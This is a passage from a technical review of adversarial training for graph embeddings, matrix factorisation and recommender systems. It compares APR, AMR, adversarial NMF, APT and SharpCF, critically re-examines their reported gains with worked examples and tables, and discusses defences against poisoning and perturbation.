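The gains also depend on the size of the model and how long it trains. Adversarial training helped very little when vectors had only two entries, probably because such a small model has little capacity to overfit. DeepWalk stopped improving after about ten epochs, and switching to adversarial training then raised performance again. Performance began to decline after about 40 epochs of adversarial training for link prediction on Cora, and after about 20 for classification on Wiki.

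As with APR, too large a budget is harmful. Dai and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 5 on Cora, Citeseer and Wiki, and performance rose at first and then collapsed. The best value was about 1.1 for Citeseer, 0.9 for Cora and 0.5 for Wiki. They suggest that denser networks need smaller budgets, since Citeseer has the fewest links per node and Wiki the most, but three networks are weak evidence for this.

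Setting the weight λ too high also hurt classification, unlike in APR. On Wiki, accuracy fell sharply once λ reached 10. Link prediction was less sensitive to λ.

The main results use the values of ε that did best in these tests, and Dai and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose them. This may exaggerate the gains a little, since ordinary DeepWalk doesn't have ε to tune.

These experiments all measure accuracy on unattacked networks, so they provide no direct evidence of how the method performs when someone has added false links or removed true ones.

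### A second set of experiments

Du and colleagues reran adversarially trained DeepWalk while developing a rival method and found much smaller gains. Average classification accuracy rose from 74.55% to 75.14% on Cora, from 51.76% to 53.14% on Citeseer and from 57.81% to 57.83% on Wiki. In link prediction, AUC fell from 0.528 to 0.520 on Citeseer but rose by 0.007 to 0.020 on Cora, Wiki and PubMed, a larger citation network.

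The two studies disagree about how much adversarial training improves classification on Cora. Ordinary DeepWalk averages about 74.5% accuracy in both, but with adversarial training the average is 78.0% in Dai and colleagues' results and 75.1% in Du and colleagues'. A weak baseline therefore can't explain the larger gain. Du and colleagues searched for good values of ε, λ and the learning rate, but they may not have found the best ones, and they had more reason to tune their own method. The link-prediction results are harder to compare because the baselines differ a lot (0.528 and 0.609 on Citeseer). It seems safe to conclude that adversarial training can improve DeepWalk, but not that a gain of 5% is typical.

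They also offer a different explanation of why the method helps. The perturbation moves the vectors in the direction that increases the loss, opposite to a training step. They argue that near the end of training it roughly undoes the last step, so the adversarial loss adds the gradient at the previous position to the gradient at the current one. This is similar to momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each training step over into the next.

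The argument has a gap. Du and colleagues prove that the loss at the perturbed position is close to the loss one step earlier, but many different positions have almost the same loss when the loss is nearly flat. The lengths also differ, because the perturbation of each vector has a fixed length, such as 0.9, while a step at the end of training with a learning rate of 0.001 is usually tiny.

Their experiment doesn't settle the matter. They compared DeepWalk trained with momentum to adversarially trained DeepWalk without it. The momentum version did at least as well on all three networks, with average accuracy of 76.32% against 74.48% on Cora, 56.87% against 56.71% on Wiki and 51.56% against 51.47% on Citeseer. But in this test, the adversarially trained model was slightly less accurate than their ordinary DeepWalk baseline on every network, so there was no gain that could be attributed to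 momentum. The learning rates also differed by a factor of at least 27.

Another part of their analysis is more convincing. DeepWalk's loss has almost no gradient for a true pair with a high score, and they show that most linked pairs in a typical network should end up with high scores. For example, two linked nodes might have two and three links in a network of 3,000 links, with four random nodes per true pair. If the vectors have enough entries to fit every pair freely, the best value of σ(s) is 0.996, so the multiplier 1 − σ(s) is only 0.004. A perturbation makes the multiplier larger, as in APR, even if it doesn't retrace the last step.

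### Knowledge graphs and signed networks

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and an embedding gives a vector to each entity and relation. In this field, "adversarial training" sometimes refers to a different method. In *KBGAN*, Cai and Wang (2017) use one embedding model to generate false facts that are hard to distinguish from true ones, and a second model learns to tell them apart. This improves the choice of negative examples without perturbing any vectors. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, describes work on resistance to attacks as in its infancy and finds that most studies propose attacks.

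The method closest to Dai and colleagues' uses random noise. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to entity vectors during training and teaches the model to predict it. The paper tests this by asking models to fill in missing entities in FB15k-237, a standard set of facts. With strong noise on the vectors, the TuckER model placed the right entity in its top ten for 23.7% of queries, compared with 40.1% for the denoising version. Without noise, the improvement was only about 0.4%. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that random noise does little for accuracy on clean data, and it shows that a model can become much more stable under noise even when that accuracy barely improves.

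Song and colleagues also compute a certified radius, a distance within which no shift of the vectors should change a correct answer. They add noise many times and count how often the model answers correctly. If it does so at least 84% of the time, for example, the radius is about one standard deviation of the noise. Strictly, the guarantee covers the most common answer over many noisy trials, not a single prediction. Despite the large gain under random noise, TuckER's guarantee against worst-case shifts barely improved. Its average radius rose only from 0.520 to 0.526 standard deviations, and the share of queries with any certified radius stayed at 25.3%.

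Signed networks have positive and negative links, such as trust and distrust between traders. An attacker can flip signs without adding or removing a link. Zhou, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Link Sign Prediction in Signed Graphs*, say that the only earlier robust model for such networks was designed for random noise and fails against targeted attacks. Their defence creates a second version of the network in which more triangles follow rules such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". It then learns the vectors by contrasting the two versions, without perturbing the vectors adversarially.

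They first tried to repair the signs directly, changing them until most triangles obeyed these rules. On a network of Bitcoin traders with 10% of the signs flipped, this raised the share of such triangles from 21% to 96%, but AUC fell from 0.751 to 0.732. Many different sets of signs satisfy the rules equally well, and the repaired network was further from the original than the flipped one.

When a network's nodes have attributes, such as the words in a paper, researchers have less need to perturb learned vectors because the attributes are inputs they can perturb directly. Du and colleagues note that most adversarial training on networks perturbs either these attributes or the links.

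## Perturbing ratings or item features, or adding fake users, during training

Ratings and the pixels of product photos are numbers, so they can be changed slightly, unlike user and item IDs. Researchers have therefore tried perturbing these inputs instead of the learned vectors. They have also tried adding artificial users without changing the existing data, which looks more like what a real attacker does.

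### Changing the ratings

In *Adversarially-Trained Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Cai, Tan and Févotte (2021) perturb the data matrix itself. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a data matrix V by the product WH of two smaller matrices, where none of the three has negative entries. For ratings, the rows of W would be user vectors and the columns of H item vectors.

The adversary adds a matrix R to the data. The closest real attack would come from someone who can rewrite genuine users' ratings, such as an insider or a thief with many stolen accounts. Li and colleagues' attacker, who can only add fake users, couldn't do this. The timing also differs from poisoning, because the adversary chooses R in response to an existing model, whereas poisoned data shapes the model.

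The objective is to choose W and H to minimise

max over R of ‖V + R − WH‖² − λ‖R‖², with V + R ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Cai and colleagues started from a fixed budget for R and replaced it with the penalty λ‖R‖² to make the problem easier to solve. A larger λ therefore means a weaker adversary, unlike in APR. It has to be above 1, since otherwise the perturbation can grow without limit.

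Ignore the condition V + R ≥ 0 for now, and write E = V − WH for the residual, the part of the data that the model fails to fit. The maximisation splits into a separate problem for each entry, which is to choose r to maximise (e + r)² − λr². The derivative is zero at r = e/(λ − 1), so the worst perturbation is R = E/(λ − 1). Substituting it gives

(λ/(λ − 1))²‖E‖² − λ‖E‖²/(λ − 1)² = λ/(λ − 1) · ‖E‖².

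Suppose a rating is 4, the prediction is 3.5 and λ is 3. The worst perturbation is 0.25, which widens the gap from 0.5 to 0.75. The loss is 0.75² − 3 × 0.25² = 0.375, which is 1.5 times the ordinary loss of 0.25.

The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss multiplied by a constant, so the same W and H minimise both.

The best factors also stay the same when the limit is on the total size of the perturbation R. If the length of R can be at most ρ, the worst R points along E and the loss becomes (‖E‖ + ρ)², which is smallest when ‖E‖ is smallest.

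APR differs from perturbing ratings because it perturbs the vectors. Changing a rating by r changes the residual by r, whatever the vectors are, but shifting a user's vector changes a predicted rating by an amount that depends on the item's vector. The model can therefore reduce the damage by changing its vectors.

The result changes if the objective also has the usual penalty on vector length. Multiplying the error by λ/(λ − 1) makes this penalty relatively weaker, and with λ = 2 it has the same effect as halving the penalty. The adversary then weakens the regularisation, so the model fits its training data more closely. The solution also changes if each rating has a separate budget ρ. The loss on an entry becomes (|e| + ρ)² = e² + 2ρ|e| + ρ², and the absolute-error term gives outliers relatively less influence.

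### Non-negativity and alternating updates

With the condition V + R ≥ 0 restored, the worst perturbation is

R = max{(V − WH)/(λ − 1), −V},

computed entry by entry. The limit matters only when a prediction is more than λ times the observed value. Take a rating of 1, a prediction of 4 and λ = 3. The unconstrained perturbation of −1.5 would make the rating negative, so the adversary stops at −1. The loss is then 4² − 3 × 1² = 13, compared with 13.5 without the limit.

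The loss is no longer a constant multiple of the squared error, so the best factors can change. The effect is strongest for zeros. The adversary can't lower a zero, so overpredicting one adds only the ordinary squared error to the loss, while squared errors on entries that don't reach the limit are multiplied by λ/(λ − 1), or doubled when λ = 2. The loss therefore penalises overpredicting zeros and very small values less than other errors of the same size. If ratings run from 1 to 5 and no prediction exceeds 5, the limit has no effect once λ reaches 5.

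To train the model, Cai and colleagues alternate between the adversary and the factors. They compute R, treat U = V + R as the data, and repeatedly apply the standard NMF updates

H ← H · (WᵀU) / (WᵀWH)

W ← W · (UHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ),

where the dot and the division work entry by entry. Multiplying by non-negative ratios keeps the factors non-negative. Once the factors have nearly stopped changing, the algorithm computes a new R.

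If the limit affects no entry, this procedure can settle only where standard NMF could also settle, because U − WH is a multiple of V − WH. But it may never settle. Suppose the rating is 4, the prediction is 3 and λ is 2. The perturbation raises the rating to 5. If the model is flexible enough to fit that exactly, its prediction becomes 5, which is 1 too high, so the next perturbation lowers the original rating from 4 to 3. The prediction then alternates between 3 and 5 without reaching 4. With λ = 5, each error would be a quarter the size of the last one.

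Cai and colleagues observed long-lasting oscillation at small λ on a set of face images and left convergence to future work. They stop training after at most 100 rounds, so the result may depend partly on the point in the oscillation at which they stop.

### Filling in hidden entries

The experiments hide part of a matrix and measure the error on the hidden entries. The data are a synthetic matrix, 2,429 small photographs of faces, and two hyperspectral images (Moffet and Madonna), which record many wavelengths of light for each pixel. The table shows the root mean squared error with half the entries hidden; lower is better. ANMF is an earlier method that perturbs only W.

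| Data | Standard NMF | ANMF | Adversarial, λ = 2 | Adversarial, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 6.41 | 7.44 | 6.27 | 6.18 |
| Faces | 0.253 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.244 |
| Moffet | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| Madonna | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.131 | 0.161 |

On the three real datasets, adversarial training with λ = 2 lowered the error by 17% to 27% compared with standard NMF. On the synthetic data, λ = 3 gave the lowest error, 6.05. The method beat standard NMF at every reported setting except λ = 2 on the synthetic data with 30% hidden. The comparison with ANMF is less informative because ANMF used default settings.

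These gains are surprisingly large, given that the unconstrained version of the method has no effect on the best model. Cai and colleagues attribute them to adversarial training's ability to improve generalisation, but the Moffet results suggest another explanation. Standard NMF's error grows almost in proportion to the share of hidden entries. It shouldn't grow this fast, because even with half the entries hidden, the model has over 200,000 left from which to learn about 13,000 parameters.

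You would expect proportional growth if training treated the hidden entries as zeros. Suppose every true value is v and zeros replace a share α of them. The best constant prediction is (1 − α)v, so the error is αv. The adversary perturbs only the observed entries, so with λ = 2 they would count twice as much as the false zeros. This would raise the best prediction and reduce the error to αv/(2 − α).

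The next table compares these formulas with the reported errors on Moffet. The value v = 0.168 comes from the standard NMF result with 90% hidden.

| Share hidden | Standard NMF, reported | Standard NMF, formula | Adversarial (λ = 2), reported | Adversarial (λ = 2), formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| 70% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
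| 90% | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.137 |

This is a close match for a model that assumes every entry is the same, but it is still only an inference from the numbers. Cai and colleagues write that applying a mask to V handles missing values, which doesn't settle whether the training loss includes the error on hidden entries. If it does, the adversary helps by giving real data more weight than false zeros, and leaving the hidden entries out of the loss might work at least as well.

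None of these experiments tests an attack. They measure how well the model fills in missing values when nobody has altered the rest.

### Changing item features

A seller can't usually edit other people's ratings but can replace a product's photo. The research questions in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a dissertation, include whether altered product images can poison a visual recommender or mislead it after training.

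Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, demonstrated the second possibility on Visual BPR (VBPR), which adds image features to a BPR model. They changed the pixels of four Pinterest images too slightly for a person to notice. The system had ranked the image a user had chosen above the other three, but it no longer did after the change.

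Their defence, Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR), uses the score

ŷ_ui = p_u · (q_i + Tc_i).

Here p_u and q_i are the usual user and item vectors, and c_i is a list of features that an image-recognition network computes from the photo. The learned matrix T converts these features into a vector with the same number of entries as p_u. AMR replaces c_i with c_i + Δ_i, where Δ_i has a length of at most ε, and minimises the ordinary BPR loss plus λ times the loss with perturbed features. As in APR, training starts from a model already trained without an adversary.

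For a single triplet, the fast gradient method moves the chosen item's features against Tᵀp_u and the unchosen item's features along it. The perturbed margin is

m′ = m − 2ε‖Tᵀp_u‖.

APR's formula has an extra term in ε² because APR perturbs the user's vector as well. AMR perturbs only the features, so the margin changes along a straight line and one gradient step finds the exact worst perturbation for that triplet. It can't overshoot. Yet AMR's accuracy also drops rapidly when ε is too large, which suggests that overshooting isn't the only reason large budgets cause trouble. (As in APR, the formula is only approximate for a batch of triplets.)

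The network that computes c_i stays fixed, so training can't weaken the perturbation by making the features longer. The model could still rely less on the photo and more on q_i. This wouldn't help with new items, because their q_i is zero and the model can use only the photo.

### Accuracy and stability with image features

Tang and colleagues used 9,844 interactions from Pinterest and 706,949 interactions with women's products on Amazon. For each user, they hid one item and ranked it against 999 items the user had not interacted with. Compared with VBPR, AMR raised nDCG for the top ten from 0.116 to 0.123 on Pinterest (6.3%) and from 0.111 to 0.117 on Amazon (5.2%). Training VBPR for another 2,000 epochs gave no such improvement, so the gains don't come simply from longer training.

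About half of the hidden items did not appear in the training data. For these items on Pinterest, nDCG roughly doubled, compared with a gain of 2.2% for the others. Their nDCG must have been low to begin with, or the overall gain would have been much larger. Still, the doubling is good evidence that AMR learned a better way to use the photos and did not just rely on them less.

The researchers then perturbed the features of the trained models. The table shows the relative fall in nDCG.

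| Perturbation budget | Pinterest, VBPR | Pinterest, AMR | Amazon, VBPR | Amazon, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 11.9% | 6.2% | 30.4% | 5.3% |
| 0.2 | 31.8% | 18.4% | 67.7% | 20.2% |

AMR was more stable in every test, especially on Amazon. This may be because the training budget that gave the best accuracy was 1 on Amazon and 0.1 on Pinterest. If Tang and colleagues used those models in these tests, every perturbation on Amazon was well within the training budget.

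AMR perturbs image features, however, while a seller changes pixels. Tang and colleagues decided against perturbing pixels because they would have to train the image network too, which is slow and could overfit such sparse data. AMR can make the recommender less sensitive to a given change in features, but it can't stop a tiny change in pixels from causing a large change in features. A changed photo might easily shift the features by more than the perturbation budget. They don't repeat their pixel attack on AMR, so the table only measures stability under shifted features.

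AMR's perturbations also differ from a real attack in their goal, because they damage rankings across the whole catalogue, whereas a seller wants to promote one product and controls only that product's photo. *Band Together* (2026) proposes adversarial training against promotion attacks on trained recommenders that combine several kinds of media. AMR also takes longer to train than VBPR, with each epoch taking about three times as long.

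### Adding helpful users

The most common attack on recommenders is to add fake accounts, and neither method resembles it. Xu, Wu and Lian (2023), in *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense*, argue that adversarial training is weak against poisoning because it was designed for attacks on trained models. Wu, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, had made a similar objection and proposed adversarial poisoning training (APT), which adds its own fake users.

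APT trains the recommender with added fake users chosen to lower the training loss, whereas an attacker chooses fake users to do the most harm. Wu and colleagues call APT's fake users ERM users, after empirical risk minimisation, the standard name for minimising the average loss on the training data. Despite the "adversarial" in its name, APT doesn't minimise a worst-case loss, because the fake users and the model's parameters are both chosen to reduce the loss.

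As in Li and colleagues' attack, a fake user affects the result only through retraining, which would take far too long to repeat for every candidate. Wu and colleagues estimate the effect instead, and *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning for Robust Recommender Systems*, a later paper on the same defence, does so with an influence function. In its standard form, giving a new user z a small weight w in training changes any quantity F that depends on the model by about

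−w ∇F · G⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where ℓ(z) is the loss on the new user's data and G is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The same estimate can guide either side. An attacker picks users who increase the harm, and the defender picks users who reduce the loss.

If F is the training loss itself, ∇F is zero once training has reached a minimum, so to a first approximation no added user can lower the loss on the existing data. The added users must therefore help in some other way, perhaps by guiding a model that hasn't finished training or by lowering the average loss because their own ratings are easy to predict.

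Users of the second kind could still make an attack harder. Li and colleagues' formula, (λI + Σ_j)⁻¹ũ, implies that a fake rating moves an item's vector less when more people have rated the item. Suppose vectors have a single entry, λ is 1, and four people with a user vector of 1 have rated an item. A fake user with the same vector moves the item's vector by 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 per unit of rating. If five harmless users with that vector also rate the item, the shift falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

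This mechanism is possible, but Wu and colleagues do not propose it, and it may fail if the data already contain fake ratings. The training loss would then include those ratings, so added users who agree with the model's current predictions could keep an item in its poisoned position instead of moving it back. Whether APT helps would depend on whether genuine ratings influence its choice of users more than fake ones do.

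Wu and colleagues also report a proof that APT raises the upper bound of robustness to poisoning, which they describe as the first proof that adversarial training improves the robustness of recommendations. But an upper bound limits how robust a system can be, so raising it allows for improvement without guaranteeing any. A guarantee against attackers would need a lower bound on robustness, or an upper bound on the damage.

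The experimental claim is more direct. Wu and colleagues tested five poisoning attacks on four real datasets and report that APT improved robustness significantly more than the defences they compared it with. It also improved ordinary accuracy in most cases. Their measure, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) give it in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, is

RI = 1 − (HR_defence − HR_original) / (HR_attack − HR_original),

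where HR is the hit ratio. For a promotion attack, suppose the target hit ratio is 2% originally, 12% after the attack and 5% after the attack with the defence in place. The defence has removed seven of the ten points that the attack added, so RI is 0.7. A value of 1 means that the defence cancels the attack completely.

RI can make a defence look impressive when the attack is weak. If the attack raises the target hit ratio from 2% to 2.5% and the defence lowers it to 2.1%, RI is 0.8, although the defence has removed only 0.4 percentage points. RI is therefore best read alongside the hit ratios.

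Test results also depend on which attacks are used. Wang, Wu and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind APT, point out that existing attacks assumed a target with no defence. They developed a defence that also adds artificial data. Three recommenders train together, and when two predict the same rating for an unrated item, that rating becomes training data for the third. They then built an attack that optimises its fake users against this defence as both develop. This attack was a greater threat than their version that ignored defences, so a defence that stops fake users designed without it in mind may do less well against an attacker who has planned for it.

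## Accuracy, popularity and coverage on undisturbed data

Most studies of recommenders report that adversarial training improves recommendations on undisturbed data. It also improves link prediction with node vectors, though it tends to make image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. The gains for recommenders vary a lot between studies and seem to come with a narrower range of recommended items.

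### APR compared with BPR

He and colleagues tested APR on business reviews from Yelp, images from Pinterest, and check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. Each dataset has between 0.7 and 1.5 million interactions. For every user, they hid one interaction (the latest on Yelp and Gowalla, a random one on Pinterest) and trained on the rest. The model then ranked every item that the user had not interacted with in the training data.

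The hit ratio here is the share of users whose hidden item ranks in the top 100. With one relevant item per user, nDCG reduces to 1 / log₂(position + 1), so a hidden item scores 0.5 in third place and 0.15 in hundredth.

| Dataset | Hit ratio, BPR | Hit ratio, APR | Gain | nDCG, BPR | nDCG, APR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.1721 | 0.1885 | 9.5% | 0.0420 | 0.0465 | 10.7% |
| Pinterest | 0.3403 | 0.3595 | 5.6% | 0.0886 | 0.0938 | 5.9% |
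| Gowalla | 0.5072 | 0.5763 | 13.6% | 0.1878 | 0.2212 | 17.8% |

He and colleagues also measured the top 50, where the gains were slightly larger. The average relative gain over all twelve comparisons was 11.2%. On Yelp, for instance, the hidden item reached the top 100 for 18.9% of users instead of 17.2%.

Longer training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers trained a model with BPR for 1,000 epochs, then continued one copy with BPR and switched another to APR. The copy that stayed on BPR barely improved, and its hit ratio on Pinterest began to fall.

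APR also did better on average than three more elaborate models. The strongest of them, NeuMF, adds a neural network to matrix factorisation, and APR beat it by an average of 2.9%. IRGAN was the only model that matched or beat APR on any measure. On Yelp, its nDCG was higher than APR's for the top 50 and equal for the top 100.

### Overfitting and easy triplets

He and colleagues regard the adversarial loss as a regulariser. On Gowalla, their model learns about 6.8 million parameters from 1.2 million interactions, so it can easily overfit. If APR works by limiting overfitting, it should help large models more than small ones, and its gains were indeed larger for longer vectors. APR with 32 entries per vector also beat BPR with 64 on all three datasets.

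Part of the contrast with images may also arise because APR perturbs the model's parameters instead of its inputs, which is closer to techniques that researchers use purely to make models generalise better.

A different explanation is that APR makes more use of triplets the model already ranks correctly. Their multiplier 1 − σ(m) is close to zero under BPR, and APR keeps it higher. Triplets with wide margins may still be useful in training, for example to correct a user's vector that relies too heavily on one trait.

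Adaptive sampling also avoids wasting time on easy triplets, by using the current model to pick harder items. According to *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024), BPR's inventors proposed it because they noticed that when training draws unchosen items uniformly at random, it increasingly draws ones that the model already ranks far down. If the thriller beats a random film by a margin of 5, the multiplier is 0.007, but it rises to 0.27 if the sampler instead finds a film that the thriller beats by only 1.

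Adaptive sampling has its own weakness, because some of the high-scoring films it picks as negatives are ones the user would like but hasn't seen. Still, it addresses the same problem as APR without using an adversary. He et al. drew their triplets at random, so their experiments don't show whether APR has any advantage over BPR trained on harder examples.

### Flat minima

Chen and colleagues offer a more geometric explanation, arguing that adversarial training favours flat minima, where the loss stays low if the parameters change a little. At a sharp minimum, a small change in the parameters raises the loss steeply.

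Suppose a model with a single parameter could settle at either of two minima during training, one sharp and one flat. The loss is 0.10 + 2x² around the sharp minimum and 0.15 + 0.5x² around the flat one, where x is the distance from the minimum. Ordinary training favours the sharp minimum because its loss is lower. But if an adversary shifts the parameter by 0.5, the loss rises to 0.60 at the sharp minimum and only to about 0.28 at the flat one, so adversarial training favours the flat one.

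Flatness might help with new data because the loss has a slightly different shape there than on the training data. If the new data shift both curves sideways by 0.3, the parameters found in training are 0.3 from the best ones. The sharp solution then has a loss of 0.28 and the flat one about 0.20.

Chen and colleagues make the connection by splitting the adversarial loss in two:

max L(Θ + Δ) = L(Θ) + [max L(Θ + Δ) − L(Θ)].

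The term in brackets measures sharpness by how far the loss can rise within the budget. Sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing method for training models that generalise better, minimises the whole expression. The expression is also APR's objective without the ordinary loss, which Chen and colleagues had found they could remove. Under the linear approximation behind the fast gradient method, the term in brackets is about ε times the length of the gradient if all the parameters share one budget. APR gives each vector its own budget, so the lengths of the separate gradients are added together instead.

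They also cite a theorem that bounds the expected loss on new data. With high probability it is at most

max L(Θ + Δ) + h(‖Θ‖² / ε²),

where L is now the training loss and h is an increasing function. The first term rewards flatness. But the second grows with the length of the vectors, and He and colleagues found that APR makes vectors longer than BPR does. APR could therefore lower one term and raise the other. The theorem also assumes independent training examples, which is doubtful when thousands of triplets share the same popular items. It gives a reason to expect flatness to help, but it doesn't prove that APR has a lower loss on new data than BPR.

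In matrix factorisation, halving every user vector and doubling every item vector changes the sharpness but leaves all the scores, and so the recommendations, the same. In the worked example for APR, where ε was 0.5, moving the vectors reduced the margin by 1.30, before the small correction in ε². After halving and doubling, the reduction is 0.92. A solution can therefore be flatter without being more accurate, so flatness can only be part of the explanation.

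To check their account, Chen and colleagues moved the parameters of trained models back and forth along a random direction. On all four of their datasets, the loss rose more steeply for BPR than for APR. This fits the theory, but even their smallest model has about 1.3 million parameters, so they tested one direction among many, and random directions reveal little about the worst one. The more accurate models were also flatter, but this doesn't establish that flatness made them accurate.

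### A cheaper variant without an adversary

If APR helps because it reduces sharpness, a method that reduces sharpness with less computation would do as well. Chen and colleagues designed Sharpness-aware Collaborative Filtering (SharpCF), a faster alternative to APR, for this purpose.

The idea is to infer the slope from the model's recent history. A gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient, so the loss falls faster where the slope is steeper. Penalising rapid falls in the loss should therefore steer training away from steep regions.

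Their derivation arrives at the past loss minus the current loss. Minimising that difference directly would reward the model for having a high loss now, so they square it. Each epoch also draws new unchosen items, which would make the losses hard to compare. They therefore compare only the scores of chosen items, and the objective becomes

L(Θ) + (λ / |B|) Σ (ŷ_ui − ŷ_ui,old)²,

where L is the BPR loss on a batch, |B| is the size of the batch and ŷ_ui,old is the score three epochs earlier. Suppose Ana's score for the thriller has risen from 4.0 to 4.6 in that time. Her contribution to the sum is 0.36, compared with 0.01 if the score had risen to 4.1.

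After these substitutions, the penalty is only loosely linked to sharpness. It slows changes in the model's predictions, regardless of the slope around them. It still worked well. The table shows nDCG for the top ten and the time per epoch in seconds.

| Dataset | nDCG, BPR | nDCG, APR | nDCG, SharpCF | Time, BPR | Time, APR | Time, SharpCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.3396 | 0.3705 | 0.4123 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
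| Gowalla | 0.1258 | 0.1375 | 0.1456 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.0446 | 0.0477 | 0.0526 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.0223 | 0.0259 | 0.0294 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

Chen and colleagues also measured recall and tested lists of twenty items. Across all sixteen comparisons, SharpCF beat BPR by an average of 18.1% and APR by 6.8%. APR's own average gain over BPR works out at about 10.5%, close to the 11.2% in the original experiments. SharpCF took only 1% to 4% longer per epoch than BPR.

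It does need more memory, because it stores old scores for every interaction. On Amazon-Book, three epochs of scores come to about 9 million numbers, roughly half as many as the model contains. The penalty's weight also needs some tuning. Values of 0.1 to 1 worked well, and accuracy fell quickly at 10.

These results weaken the case for using an adversary if better recommendations are the only aim. A rule that doesn't search for harmful perturbations improved accuracy more than APR did and took almost no extra time. A flat curve in one random direction isn't enough to establish whether such a rule also protects the model against harmful perturbations.

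### Smaller gains in other experiments

APR's gain was much smaller in an independent study. In *Comparative Study of Adversarial Training Methods for Cold-Start Recommendation*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2021) tried many variants of adversarial training on two recipe sites, Allrecipes and MeishiChina. With APR's combination of losses, nDCG for the top ten rose by 0.9% on Allrecipes (from 0.3139 to 0.3166) and 2.7% on MeishiChina (from 0.2016 to 0.2071).

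This is not an exact replication. Ma and colleagues describe perturbing only the item vectors, whereas APR perturbs the user vectors too, and they don't mention starting from a trained BPR model. Each test ranked a user's items against 500 randomly chosen ones instead of the whole catalogue, which makes the task easier and might hide some of the benefit. But they searched over seven orders of magnitude for the perturbation budget ε, so a badly chosen budget is unlikely to explain the result.

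When they trained on the adversarial loss alone, the gain over BPR was only about 0.1% on each dataset, no better than with random noise. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' finding that the ordinary loss is redundant, perhaps because their models had already been trained with BPR.

For recommenders that use photos, Ma and colleagues compared a version of AMR with random noise on the image features. AMR raised nDCG by 1.2% on Allrecipes and 4.2% on MeishiChina, while random noise raised it by 1.5% and 2.7%. This is surprising because random noise barely helped DeepWalk, and it suggests that part of AMR's benefit comes simply from disturbing the features. The differences are small, though, and Ma and colleagues report no significance tests.

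*Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* also reports that APR raised nDCG for the top ten, measured before any perturbation, from 0.2033 to 0.2421 on LastFM music plays, but only from 0.0447 to 0.0462 on MovieLens 1M. Chen and colleagues found a relative gain almost three times as large on MovieLens 1M, using vectors twice as long and a different choice of hidden ratings.

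The next table compares the gains in nDCG, measured over the top 100 for He and colleagues and the top ten for the others.

| Experiment | Gain from APR in nDCG | Length penalty in the BPR baseline |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yelp 10.7%, Pinterest 5.9%, Gowalla 17.8% | Tuned |
| Chen and colleagues | MovieLens 1M 9.1%, Gowalla 9.3%, Yelp2018 7.0%, Amazon-Book 16.1% | None in the stated loss |
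| *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* | LastFM 19.1%, MovieLens 1M 3.4% | None |
| Ma and colleagues | Allrecipes 0.9%, MeishiChina 2.7% | Not stated |

### How much could a better baseline supply?

The last column matters because a length penalty is the usual way to prevent overfitting in matrix factorisation. If APR is a regulariser, comparing it with an unregularised model shows only that some regularisation helps, which is already known. He and colleagues ran the fairest comparison in this respect, because they tuned the length penalty for BPR, and APR still beat it by 11.2% on average. A length penalty alone therefore probably can't produce the whole gain, at least on their datasets.

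They draw a stronger conclusion, that adversarial regularisation is more effective than a length penalty. Part of their evidence is that vectors grow longer under APR, but this growth doesn't indicate which method generalises better.

Even a tuned length penalty leaves out much of what BPR can do. Milogradskii and colleagues list several features that affect its accuracy:

- separate length penalties for users, chosen items and unchosen items;
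- a bias for each item, which adds a number b_i to the score so that it becomes b_i + p_u · q_i;
- the choice of optimiser;
- adaptive sampling of unchosen items.

Of the eight third-party implementations they examined, only one had all three length penalties and none had adaptive sampling. They report that departures from the original design made some implementations perform up to 50% worse, a loss several times larger than the gain APR typically brings. With careful tuning, BPR came close to the best recent methods, and on a large dataset of song plays it beat Mult-VAE, a well-known neural model, by 10% in nDCG.

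Milogradskii and colleagues did not test APR, and their 50% figure describes the worst implementation, not a typical one. But the baseline in He and colleagues' experiments had no item bias and drew unchosen items at random. The published numbers don't show how much of the 11.2% gain would remain if both models had an item bias and adaptive sampling. The benefits of APR and these features might also add up. Adaptive sampling finds harder triplets but does not penalise long user vectors, whereas a single step of APR can.

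The tuning was also slightly unequal, because He et al. tuned ε and λ for APR on top of the settings it shares with BPR. They used separate validation data, which limits APR's advantage from the extra tuning.

He and colleagues hid each user's latest interaction for testing, which lets the model learn from what other users did afterwards. Both models benefit from this, but perhaps not equally. Milogradskii and colleagues recommend instead training on everything before a certain date and testing on what came later.

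It is reasonable to expect some gain from APR over a plain BPR model, but not to count on 11%, because the gains in these results range from about 1% to 19%. Chen and colleagues' method, which needs less computation, suggests that other regularisers can match APR's gain.

### A narrower range of recommendations

Accuracy is averaged over users, and it can improve while a system recommends fewer different items. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations* includes two measures of the variety of recommendations in lists of ten. Coverage is the number of items that appear in at least one user's list. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the recommendations are spread over those items and is highest when every item appears equally often.

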